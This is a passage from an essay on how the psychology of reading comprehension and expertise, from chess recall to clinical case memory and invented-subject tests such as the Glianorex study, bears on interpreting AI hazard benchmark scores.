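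Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn call the study fatally flawed. Sixteen pupils per group are too few to detect a modest effect of reading skill, and Recht and Leslie narrowed the gap between the two reading groups by excluding poor readers with very weak vocabularies. Failing to find an effect in such a study is not evidence that there is none. This criticism is right, but the two critics are wrong to infer from the overlapping standard deviations of the scores that the groups did not differ in reading skill at all. A standard deviation measures how much individual pupils vary. With 16 pupils in a group, the uncertainty in the group's average is only a quarter as large, so two averages can differ reliably even when the standard deviations overlap a great deal.

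Good readers seem to have had a real advantage, judging by the published figures. Averaged over both levels of baseball knowledge, they retold 100.0 statements and poor readers 81.1. The reported error variance for this measure is 791.5, which gives the difference of 18.9 a standard error of √(791.5 × 2/32), or 7.0. A gap at least this large, 2.7 standard errors, would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. For correct moves, the gap is 3.1 standard errors, which would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The same arithmetic closely reproduces the published test results for baseball knowledge. Recht and Leslie did not report these comparisons for reading skill because a combined test across all eight of their measures had fallen short of significance. Two measures picked out afterwards are weaker evidence than a planned test, and reading skill made almost no difference to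 how pupils sorted the sentences.

On this interpretation, prior knowledge and reading skill both helped, but knowledge accounts for about 55% of the variation in how many statements students retold, and reading skill for only about 5%. Both percentages would be smaller in an ordinary class, because the study left out students with middling scores.

### Football and general aptitude

Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, tested larger groups of German schoolchildren with a story about a football match. Their first experiment had 576 children from the third, fifth and seventh grades. A 13-question quiz on football divided them into experts and novices, and a test of verbal aptitude divided each group again. The children heard the story twice, with the text in front of them, and answered ten questions on it about 15 minutes later.

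Three of those questions required inferences, because the researchers had left information out of the story. Among fifth-graders, experts with low aptitude drew an average of 2.49 of the three inferences correctly, while novices with high aptitude drew only 1.36. Experts with high aptitude averaged 2.25, so higher aptitude gave experts no advantage.

In the second experiment, 185 children retold the story freely. The third-grade experts recalled between 13 and 14 of its 36 ideas, as many as the seventh-grade novices. Earlier studies of chess had found that children who play well can remember positions better than adult novices. Schneider and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the children's exact scores, because dividing children into two groups discards information. Aptitude typically explained 1–3% of the variation in a measure, while football knowledge usually explained more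 than 25% and as much as 45%.

In the second experiment, experts did not do significantly better than novices on a recognition test, in which the children read 24 sentences and said which had been in the story. Experts did much better when they had to retell the story and somewhat better when they filled gaps in its text. Schneider and colleagues suggest that novices do better the more prompts they get. The options in a multiple-choice test are prompts too, which may be why showing them narrowed the gap between larger and smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical comparison. The tasks differ, though, because recognising a sentence from a story is less demanding than choosing an answer to a medical question.

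### Where general skill makes a difference

Schneider and colleagues hesitated to generalise from the football story because it was easy enough for third-graders to read without trouble. They contrast it with a 1981 experiment in which Bransford and colleagues asked fifth-graders to learn a passage about robots. That passage was harder and required more complex inferences, and even the better learners probably knew little about robots. High-aptitude children were clearly better at using what they knew to draw inferences, while the weaker ones did so only when prompted. Schneider and colleagues conclude that general comprehension matters more when the task is harder and the reader knows less about the subject.

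Their own first experiment contains a hint of this. The story contained planted contradictions. For example, the hero is described first as a fast player and later as slow and sluggish, which a careful reader can notice without knowing football. Among seventh graders, high-aptitude children caught more contradictions than low-aptitude children with similar football knowledge (1.50 against 1.11 out of three among football experts). Aptitude made no significant difference among the younger children.

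Questions on viruses or chemical synthesis resemble the robot passage more than the football story, because they are difficult and few test-takers know the field well. The percentages from the football study therefore probably understate how much general comprehension contributes to a hazard score.

How a text is written also affects how much prior knowledge a reader needs. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues gave pupils versions of a biology text that differed in coherence, meaning how explicitly they connected sentences and sections. Pupils who knew little about the subject benefited from the more coherent versions. Those who knew more did better with a less coherent one on tasks that depended on a situation model, such as inference questions. The researchers' explanation is that these pupils had to use their knowledge to fill the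 gaps in the text. In the sourdough recipe, adding a sentence such as "A starter full of gas floats" would help a novice a great deal, but might keep a baker from thinking about why the test works.

### An expert and a novice read the same case reports

*CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) offers a comparison closer to technical prose than baseball or football, though a very small one. Its dataset has about 100,000 fill-in-the-gap questions on clinical case reports, which are detailed accounts of unusual patients. Each report ends with lessons from the case. Each question is one of these lessons with a medical term removed, which the reader has to supply from the rest of the report. In one example, the missing term is "enuresis", in a lesson that patients with ADHD have it more often, but a report might say only "bedwetting".

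Two people with a background in linguistics, only one of whom had medical training, answered a sample of 100 questions. Each question took them about 15 minutes, including the reading. The medical expert gave exactly the right term 35 times and the novice 31 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The expert's lead was clearer on F1, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. For example, answering "kidney failure" when the correct answer is "acute kidney failure" scores 80%. The expert averaged 53.7% and the novice 45.1%.

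Šuster and Daelemans attribute the expert's lead mainly to questions that required inferences from medical knowledge, on which the expert was ten points ahead. They explain this with Kintsch's theory. A novice must consciously work out how the things in a report are related, whereas an expert does it more or less automatically and so builds a better situation model.

With only one expert and one novice, the gap between their scores could also come from differences in patience or general reading skill. About 16% of the questions had no answer in the report, which limited how high either reader could score. The novice, with little or no medical knowledge, still earned 84% of the expert's F1 score. Careful reading can make up for much of a lack of specialised knowledge when the reader has the text and the question is about something in it.

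### Why no test measures comprehension alone

Subtracting a model's score on hazardous texts from its score on ordinary ones doesn't reliably isolate specialised knowledge, because the human experiments show that a reader's score on ordinary texts also depends on how well she knows their subjects. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about bread recipes and 60% on equally intricate questions about laboratory work. The model may lack laboratory knowledge, but the 80% already reflects whatever it has learned about bread, so that score overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar text.

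Averaging over many subjects reduces the influence of any one of them, but the score still depends on knowledge. Schneider and colleagues make this point about intelligence tests, which typically sample knowledge from many fields. On one view they cite, people with high aptitude know facts in many fields, while people with low aptitude have experience of only a few. A low score may then partly reflect how many unfamiliar subjects the test included.

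A second difficulty is that readers may answer questions on familiar subjects from memory instead of from the text. *Learning New Information from Text*, a study of average and poor readers, compared what they learned from passages when their prior beliefs were correct, wrong or absent. Both groups learned new information more readily than they corrected mistaken beliefs. When a passage contradicted a prior belief, they answered from the belief. Someone who has hardly used the passage can therefore score highly on a control test about a well-known subject, as some students did on the SAT without seeing the passages.

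Comprehension is still a real ability. The good readers in the baseball study retold more at both levels of knowledge, and the older high-aptitude children noticed contradictions that others missed. Researchers can estimate how much reading skill contributes by comparing readers with equal knowledge, as these studies did, but no test can remove the influence of knowledge entirely, because every text has a subject.

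### Do the findings apply to language models?

There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. The baseball and football experiments mostly tested memory. Children read a story and then reproduced it, and knowing the game helped them organise the events in memory. A language model that answers questions about a supplied passage usually still has every word of it available, so the advantage that knowledge gives to human recall may shrink or vanish. CliCR is closer to a model's situation because its readers had to find an answer to a question rather than retell the report. The advantage from prior knowledge was much smaller in that study.

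McClelland and colleagues remarked in 2020 that models like GPT-3 were already trained on more text than a person could process in a lifetime. A leading model will have a good deal of knowledge about baseball, football, laundry and sourdough, while a child may know nothing about baseball. If all the models in a comparison have good knowledge of a subject, differences in knowledge can't explain much of the difference in their scores on it. A control test on familiar subjects would then be a fairer measure of comprehension for models than for children. On a hazard test, by contrast, filtering and the choice of training documents can leave one model with much more knowledge than another.

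There is early, limited evidence that language models build something like a situation model. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George, and a reader needs to know how phone calls work to tell which. For comparison, the researchers wrote versions in which grammar alone shows who is meant, because one candidate is plural and the verb agrees with only one of them.

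Yamakoshi and colleagues then copied pieces of the internal activity of a small model, ALBERT, from one sentence of a pair to the other, to see which pieces changed its answer. Information about the situation spread through other parts of the sentence before it affected the pronoun, whereas grammatical information took a more direct path. They describe this as preliminary evidence of separate pathways, and warn that it does not show that language models build the same situation models as people. ALBERT got both sentences of a pair right only 31.5% of the time when the answer depended on the situation, compared with 88.5% when it depended on grammar. On the situational pairs, GPT-4 scored 67.3% when it could reason in writing first, and people scored 94.1%. Today's leading models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

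Kintsch's account makes a prediction that researchers could test on filtered models. They would give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same technical passage and ask two kinds of question about it. The two models should score about equally on questions that the passage answers outright, as O'Brien and colleagues' models nearly did. The filtered model should score lower on questions about what would happen if a step in the procedure changed, because the passage does not supply the knowledge needed to work that out. If it scored as well as the unfiltered model on both kinds, its general comprehension would be enough to answer questions that human readers seem to need knowledge of the subject to answer.

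## What does the psychology of expertise say about what a test can detect?

The baseball and football studies compared children who knew a game with children who did not. Other psychologists have studied people with years of practice, and have tried to show that these experts do well because they know their field, not because they have better memories in general. Anyone interpreting a hazard score also has to separate specialised knowledge from general ability. The psychologists' best-known way of doing this was a control test.

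### Chess positions, real and scrambled

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory, while weaker players could not. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Chase and Simon made the others by moving the pieces in such positions to random squares. The random-board averages below come from Gobet and Simon (1996), *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, who read them off a graph.

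| Pieces placed correctly, on average | Beginner | Club player | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions | about 4 | about 8 | about 16 |
| Random positions | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The chess master remembered about four times as many pieces as the beginner on real boards, but no more on random ones. An exceptional general memory should have helped him on both, so his advantage depended on how the pieces were arranged. The random board is a good control because it removes the familiar arrangement but keeps the pieces, time limit and task the same. However, the experiment had only three players, and each saw only two random middle-game boards in the memory task.

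Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to *chunking*. People can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, but a familiar group counts as one item. Someone who reads English remembers "sourdough" as one word, while someone who doesn't know the alphabet has to remember nine shapes. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put down the pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. On real boards, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. Random boards contain few such groups, so a master has to remember the pieces almost one by one.

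Chase and Simon expected everyone to remember about the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. They suspected that the master was partly working out where pieces ought to be. De Groot had noted that a player can get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position from master games. Part of the master's score of 62% may therefore be informed guessing, like that of the baker who picks the only true statement without seeing the question. A later experiment, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported the two-second rule, but its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

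### What survives the scrambling

Strong chess players remember even random positions slightly better than weak players do, though textbooks taught for two decades that experts lose their advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with random boards, and the strongest players outscored the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. Most of the others had also reported no significant difference, because the effect is small and few players took part.

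Chess players have numerical ratings, so Gobet and Simon could measure the size of the effect. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real boards and one more from random boards. Gobet and Simon found no sign that stronger players guessed more. Their main explanation is that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

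How much does this matter to someone using random boards as a control? Let *K* be the lead that chess knowledge gives on real boards, *M* any lead from better general memory, and *c* the fraction of *K* that survives on random boards. The stronger player then leads by *K* + *M* on real boards and by *cK* + *M* on random ones. Subtracting the random-board lead from the real-board lead gives

(*K* + *M*) − (*cK* + *M*) = (1 − *c*)*K*

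With Gobet and Simon's figures, the subtraction gives 5 − 1 = 4 pieces. If the stronger player's general memory is no better (*M* = 0), then *K* is 5, and the subtraction understates the effect of chess knowledge by a fifth. If the one-piece lead comes entirely from general memory (*c* = 0), 4 is correct.

The two leads alone can't show which is right. Gobet and Simon favour chess knowledge, partly because their computer program remembered more of a random board after it had learned more chunks from real games. They also cited reviews that found no link between chess skill and general mental ability. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) weakened that second argument in *Checking the academic selection argument*, which pooled the research and found that chess players outperform non-players on skills related to intelligence. This doesn't show that masters outperform club players on those skills,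 but *M* may not be exactly zero.

Experts' advantage on scrambled material extends beyond chess. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found that experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments, which also covered music, sport and computer programming. In the 28 samples with enough data, expertise correlated with recall of random material at 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. The correlation for programming was 0.36. In those experiments, researchers usually shuffled the lines of a program but left each line intact, so a programmer could still read it. Music had the highest correlation, 0.69, but the scrambled material in some of the music experiments was only five notes on a stave, which Sala and Gobet think was too short to be very random.

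A control test that shares a hazard test's field-specific vocabulary and methods probably also draws on some of the field's knowledge. Suppose a model trained on laboratory papers leads a filtered model by 20 points on a hazard test and by 4 on a harmless test about laboratory work. If the laboratory papers account for part of the 4 points, the difference of 16 underestimates what they contributed to the hazard score. This bias doesn't weaken a finding that specialised knowledge matters, but it could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that it doesn't.

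### Sorting problems by how to solve them

Chess recall shows that experts group things differently from novices, and a test can measure that grouping directly. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the cards, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve the problems.

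The undergraduates and the doctoral students both sorted the physics problems into between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on a slope. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law of physics that solves them. Six of the eight paired two problems that look quite different but are both solved using conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, so a test that rewarded speed would have wrongly ranked the undergraduates higher.

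In the first set of problems, those that looked alike could have happened to share a physical law. Chi and colleagues therefore wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws and the same law applied to different objects. Two of the problems were identical except for the final question. Two others mentioned energy but were solved using conservation of momentum, and a novice labelled them "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 by the law the researchers had intended.

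The same design works for bread. Three cards could each describe a dough that barely rises: one very sweet, one very salty, and one mildly sweet but kept in a cold larder. A beginner may pair the two sweet doughs, while a baker pairs the very sweet one with the salty one, because in both the sugar or salt has drawn water out of the yeast. If all three cards had been about sugar, their choices would have revealed less about how either person understood the problem.

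When Chi and colleagues asked physics experts and novices to circle the words that mattered for a problem's difficulty, both groups circled much the same ones, but the experts inferred more from them. One expert guessed from "dropped" and "height" that conservation of energy might apply, then confirmed it by checking that the rest of the problem described a clear before and after. A question that a test-taker can answer by matching a keyword to a topic would not detect this difference.

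The difference between the groups was probably less sharp than these results suggest. The evidence from the second set of problems comes from only four people's sortings, and the "experts" in the first study were still students. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task, including some of the original problems, to much larger groups and found a much wider spread of skill among beginners. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, which covers three classes of more than a hundred students each, they call sorting one of several proxies for expertise.

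Sorting by principle also doesn't require specialised knowledge if everybody learns the principle. Someone who remembers osmosis from school could pair the sweet and salty doughs without ever having baked. A sorting question can show that a model understands a problem beyond its wording, but it can detect specialised knowledge only if the principle belongs to the specialty.

### When students remember more than doctors

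In chess, better players remember more, but medical researchers found that this doesn't hold for doctors. In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) showed 120 people a 270-word description of a patient with an infected heart valve. The participants were 24 first-year students of other health professions (who stood in for laypeople), 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year, and 24 specialists in internal medicine. They read the case for three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds, then wrote down everything they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

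Diagnosis improved steadily with training, but recall did not. When participants had three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more than the specialists, who recalled less than the laypeople. This is called the *intermediate effect*. The effect disappeared when they had only 30 seconds, and the specialists and sixth-year students recalled the most. Cutting the reading time sharply reduced the students' recall but hardly changed the specialists'. A recall test would therefore rank the same groups differently depending on the reading time.

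Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute the effect to *encapsulation*. A student connects the symptoms one by one to mechanisms in the body, which takes time but leaves a detailed memory. With experience, networks of these details are condensed into a few summary concepts. One specialist's account of the case consisted almost entirely of summaries like "septic syndrome". That concept alone covers 26 of the 71 statements in the case description, but a marker who counts statements gives it little credit. The specialists produced five times as many summaries as the sixth-year students.

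Experts who leave out details may still know them. In a review, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) propose that doctors keep their older, more detailed knowledge and fall back on it when the summaries don't fit a case. *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that fits this view. Instructions encouraging participants to analyse a case in detail changed only the experts' recall.

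Later experiments have not always shown the intermediate effect. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reports no such effect in a close repeat of the 1993 experiment with four cases. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find it in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than experts. Diagnosis, however, improved with experience in all three studies. It is therefore better than recall for a test meant to rank people by expertise, whether or not the intermediate effect is general.

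Even a concise, expert summary of a case doesn't show which specialty its writer knows. *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 2000) reports that when physicians were given cases from outside their own field, the share of summary concepts again rose with expertise. Medical experience seems to change how doctors approach any case, much as general comprehension carries over from one subject to another.

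### Knowledge that is hard to write down

All these tests ask people to put what they know into words or to sort written cards. Some of what experts know is hard to express in either way. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge* and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who ride a bicycle can't say how they keep their balance.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and had learned things from them that the papers left out.

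Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995) describe a similar case in *The Knowledge-Creating Company*. Engineers at the Japanese firm Matsushita were designing a home bread machine, but its loaves came out badly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then built a machine that imitated this motion.

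Once Tanaka had described the twist, anyone could put it in a manual or an exam. Some tacit knowledge is therefore just knowledge that nobody has written down yet, and a language model can learn it once someone does, perhaps in a forum post. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was meant to cover practical know-how, but it could include only what its writers were able to state in a question and an answer key. A written test can't measure a baker's feel for when to stop kneading, so a model's score, high or low, is no evidence of whether it could convey that feel to a beginner.

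### Passing as a physicist

Collins had spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He could follow their arguments and joke with them, but he had never built a detector or published a result in their field. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*, a command of a field's language gained by talking with its specialists. *Contributory expertise*, which Collins lacked, is the ability to do the field's work. On their account, people who have contributory expertise usually have interactional expertise too.

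Collins tested this, and Giles (2006) reported the result in *Nature* in *Sociologist fools physics judges*. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field each answered. One question was whether a detector with two arms could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. Nine researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

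Nine judges is a small sample. Even if as many as 28% of such physicists could have recognised Collins's answers, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none of the nine would. The judges also could not ask their own follow-up questions.

Collins, Evans and two colleagues used a better design in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). Colour-blind people generally managed to pass as people with normal colour vision, but judges generally caught people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, whereas few people hear much talk about perfect pitch. The comparison supports the claim that exposure to a community's language explains the difference.

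Critics doubt that language separates so neatly from practice. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2007), a debate with Collins, the philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus argue that understanding talk about a skill depends on bodily experience. In *The value of practice* (2016), Ribeiro and Lima argue that practitioners can make judgements that someone who has only talked with them can't. If they are right, sufficiently searching questions would have exposed Collins, perhaps by describing a fault that the physicists had met in the laboratory but never discussed. His success would then have depended as much on the choice of the seven questions as on his expertise.

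The boundary is also blurred in fields where much of the work is talking or writing. A theorist contributes by writing arguments, and a programmer by writing code. In cyber security, the answer to a question can be a working program, so an examiner can run it instead of judging whether it sounds right. In biology, by contrast, answering a question about a failed experiment is very different from repeating the experiment successfully.

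Like Collins's test, VCT rewards answers that specialists accept, so a high score is evidence of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. That isn't reassuring in itself, because a person who can't do a job may still give useful advice to someone who is doing it. Laboratory trials with novices are the way to find out how useful a model's advice is to a beginner.

### Which questions these findings favour

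Research on human experts suggests that a hazard test should ask for diagnosis rather than recall. A good question would describe the raw findings and leave out the expert's summary term, since a word like "septic" gives away part of the diagnosis. A good test would also include questions that look alike but depend on different principles, as Chi and colleagues did, so that a model can't succeed by matching keywords to a topic.

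Under VCT's all-or-nothing marking, a virologist who finds the main cause of a fault at once but misjudges one minor statement gets no credit for the question. If virologists think in summaries, as Schmidt and Boshuizen's specialists did, this marking may partly explain their low scores. Markers should score the main cause separately from the details, to show whether virologists found it.

Language models differ from chess players and doctors in ways that limit the comparison. The chess experiments depend on people's short-term memory holding only a handful of items. A model with a description of the board in its prompt can copy a random position as easily as a real one, so it would not show the difference that Chase and Simon relied on. A closer equivalent would compare how well a model predicts the next line of real technical text and of scrambled text. Rathi and Radford used a similar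 measure when they tested how well their filtered models predicted medical prose.

Models also do not go through the stages of a medical career. A model can produce a student's long list of details and an expert's short diagnosis in one answer, so the length of its recall does not show how far its expertise has developed. Sorting problems is also a less reliable test for models. Chi and colleagues took their first 24 problems from a popular textbook, and a model may have read them together with solutions that name the law to use. An examiner needs unpublished problems to find out whether the model recognises the principle or remembers the label.

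Collins's case is the least like a model's. He believed that fluency in a field comes from long immersion in conversation with its members, and reading its literature is not enough. Models learn mostly from written text, yet on VCT they agree with a panel of virologists more often than other virologists do. Either reading as much as models do can replace those conversations, or written questions with a fixed answer key are too easy to show whether it has.

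## What do tests on invented subjects show?

Asking about an invented subject is one way to find out how much a written question reveals about its answer. No model can have learned a subject that doesn't exist, so a score above chance must come from something other than knowledge of the subject. Options-only testing of real questions can't rule out that knowledge.

### An organ that doesn't exist

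Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models*, worked with GPT-4 to invent the Glianorex, a gland in the chest that supposedly regulates emotions. GPT-4 wrote a textbook about it and 264 four-option questions, then translated both into French. Models that had not seen the textbook answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the study, a physician wrote the basic facts about the organ. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded them into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model then wrote questions from its own textbook, one subsection at a time, in the style of the American medical licensing exam. This produced 488 questions in English (264 from GPT-4 Turbo and 224 from Claude), each with a French translation.

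The 14 models tested, again without the textbook, averaged 63.8%. After the usual correction for blind guessing, that is 52%, so the models worked out the answers to about half of the questions on a subject they could not know. Two physicians each got 27% on a sample of 100 English questions. They said the questions relied heavily on fictional terms and they had resorted to guessing. With only 100 questions, 27% is statistically indistinguishable from the 25% expected by chance, but it is low enough to rule out a true accuracy near 64%.

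The models' English scores also correlated with their scores on MedQA, the set of real medical exam questions. The correlation was 0.77, a little below the 0.81 to 0.875 that Ren and colleagues found between WMDP and general ability. A test on an invented subject, which no model has knowledge of, can therefore rank models much as a medical exam does.

### Did medical training help?

Two of the 14 models, Internist.ai and Meerkat, are versions of the general model Mistral 7B that were given further medical training. The table compares them with Mistral and with two OpenAI models.

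| Accuracy in per cent | English, GPT-4 Turbo's questions | English, Claude's questions | French, GPT-4 Turbo's questions | French, Claude's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 54 | 56 | 50 |
| Internist.ai 7B | 64 | 61 | 61 | 59 |
| Meerkat 7B | 66 | 57 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 72 | 69 | 71 |

Griot and colleagues conclude that medical training helped in English but not in French. Their figures support this only for Meerkat. Internist.ai beat Mistral in all four columns, by about six points overall in English and seven in French. Each overall lead is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference but does not establish one.

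Medical training can't have taught either model about the Glianorex. It may have taught them medical vocabulary and typical patterns of disease, or given them practice with exam questions. Meerkat trained only on multiple-choice questions, and Internist.ai trained on a mix of general text, medical textbooks and questions, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. In either case, when a medical model beats a general one on a real exam, part of its lead may come from something other than knowledge of the facts being tested.

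### How a model answers without knowing

To see what the models were using to choose answers, Griot and colleagues ran further tests on a newer model, DeepSeek-V3. It scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer options. The options alone therefore accounted for slightly less than half of its 45-point margin over chance.

One of the published examples shows how a question about an imaginary organ can help. The patient works night shifts, takes little exercise, lives on processed food and drinks alcohol. The correct option prescribes a plan for his body clock, exercise, a dietary supplement and no more alcohol, along with a laboratory test and stress management. Two of the other options propose surgery and a transplant. A reader can match the treatments to the man's habits without having any idea what a Glianorex is. (The correct option is also the longest.)

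DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.3% when asked to reason in writing before answering, almost the same as when it answered directly. If most of its correct answers had needed a long chain of inference, writing out the steps should have helped. The researchers also read a selection of these written explanations. In some, the model made up facts about the organ, which mostly led to wrong answers. In others, it assumed that an imaginary autoimmune disease would behave like real ones, which sometimes worked. It also used exam technique, such as the rule that a very specific answer is often correct when the others are generic. These explanations are weak evidence, and without a count of how often each approach appeared, there is no way to tell how much any of them contributed to the 70% score.

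Length was probably not the main cue. Despite the example above, the options DeepSeek-V3 chose did not differ significantly in length from the ones it rejected.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Language models wrote the questions, which may have made them unusually easy for other language models. The question-writing model could base the correct option on a textbook passage but had to make up the three wrong ones, so the correct option may differ in style. Griot and colleagues used two question-writing models to guard against the peculiarities of either. GPT-4 Turbo did no better on its own questions than on Claude's, so the questions probably don't contain cues that only the model that wrote them can use. Habits that all language models share would still be present in the questions.

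The researchers argue that such biases can't explain the whole gap, since the physicians scored so low. This argument assumes that people and models are equally sensitive to the same cues. If model-written text contains patterns that models pick up and people don't, those patterns would produce the result the study found.

A second problem is that real medical knowledge can help answer questions about the invented Glianorex. One of its diseases is "Glianorexiditis", and anyone who knows that "-itis" means inflammation can infer something about it. The same would happen with an invented grain called tolvet. Suppose a question states that tolvet flour contains no gluten and asks why a tall loaf made from it collapses. A baker will answer correctly because she knows that gluten traps gas in dough, but she can only guess if asked which month farmers harvest tolvet. Test-takers have no prior knowledge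 of an invented subject's own facts, but they can still use real knowledge from neighbouring fields wherever the invented facts follow real logic.

The physicians are also a weak standard of comparison. There were only two, and they had to rate the English of each question as well as answer it. Both knew the format, having taken at least one part of the licensing exam in the previous five years. But ordinary exams test medical knowledge, and doctors who meet a page of unknown terms may give up and pick at random. That would explain why they scored at chance on a test that included questions as transparent as the one about the night-shift worker. These two doctors' failure to use the cues doesn't show that people can't use them.

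The 64% therefore seems to measure how easily a language model can guess the answers to these 488 questions. Griot and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt multiple-choice medical exams in general. But professional examiners write the licensing exam, and their questions may contain far fewer clues to the answers.

### What a repeat should change

People should write the questions for an invented test, ideally the same people who write the real test it is meant to check. If model drafts are unavoidable, people should at least correct them. For *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted questions and answers about encyclopaedia articles, and human reviewers had to change nearly half of them.

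The answer options should match in length and specificity, since DeepSeek-V3 explicitly favoured specific answers. The human test-takers should include people who are good at exams, and the researchers should tell them that the subject is imaginary and to use every clue they can find.

The Glianorex study also lacks an open-book condition, so nobody knows how many of its questions have a clear correct answer. The reviewers found small contradictions between sections of the textbooks, including slightly different locations for the organ. These can't mislead a model that has never read the textbooks, as Griot and colleagues point out, but they could well mislead one that has, and an open-book test would reveal them.

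With an invented subject, unlike a real one, the writer can add another safeguard by choosing the correct option at random. She might ask how millers keep tolvet flour fresh, write four equally plausible answers, such as chilling it or lightly toasting it, and then draw one at random to put in the textbook. Neither skill with cues nor knowledge of real flour can raise the expected closed-book score above 25%, so whatever a model gains when it receives the textbook must come from reading it. This design is good for measuring how well a model learns from text, but it is useless as a baseline for a hazard test, because real answers aren't chosen at random and a good reasoner can often work them out.

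Finally, models can learn about an invented subject once material on it is published. The Glianorex textbooks and questions are freely available online. The 14 models in the main comparison all came out before the first version of the study. DeepSeek-V3 came out afterwards, but it scored about as well as GPT-4o, so there is no sign that it had memorised the answers. *RepLiQA* (2024), a collection of invented documents with five questions each, was released in five instalments, which *Citation Failure* (2025), a paper that uses the collection, dates from June 2024 to June 2025. Holding some questions back lets researchers test a new model on material that was not public during its training.

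### The same world with different names

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) explains that a low score on an invented subject is hard to interpret on its own, because the reasoning may have been too difficult or the model may have lacked background knowledge that it normally relies on. The researchers therefore built two versions of one world. They had a language model turn 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, into more than 6,000 short articles. One version uses the real names. In the other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

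Each of the 1,200 questions exists in both versions and requires combining facts from two or more articles. One asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born (Vancouver, after George Vancouver). The models had to write their own answers, which the researchers scored by F1, the measure of word overlap that the CliCR study also used.

Without the articles, the six models scored about 20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. Models also had no textbook for the Glianorex questions, but they averaged 64% there. SynthWorlds has no options to choose from, and general knowledge doesn't reveal where Caleb Ardent was born. When a test has no such cues and its facts are arbitrary, the closed-book score falls to the level expected from the simple argument about invented subjects.

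When Gu and colleagues supplied ten articles, including all those needed, the models did as well on the invented world as on the real one, or better. The researchers suggest that real names sometimes distract a model from the text by calling up what it already knows. For this kind of task, then, a model can learn facts from a text and combine them without prior knowledge of the people and places involved. This goes beyond the result from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered model only had to find an answer in a single abstract.

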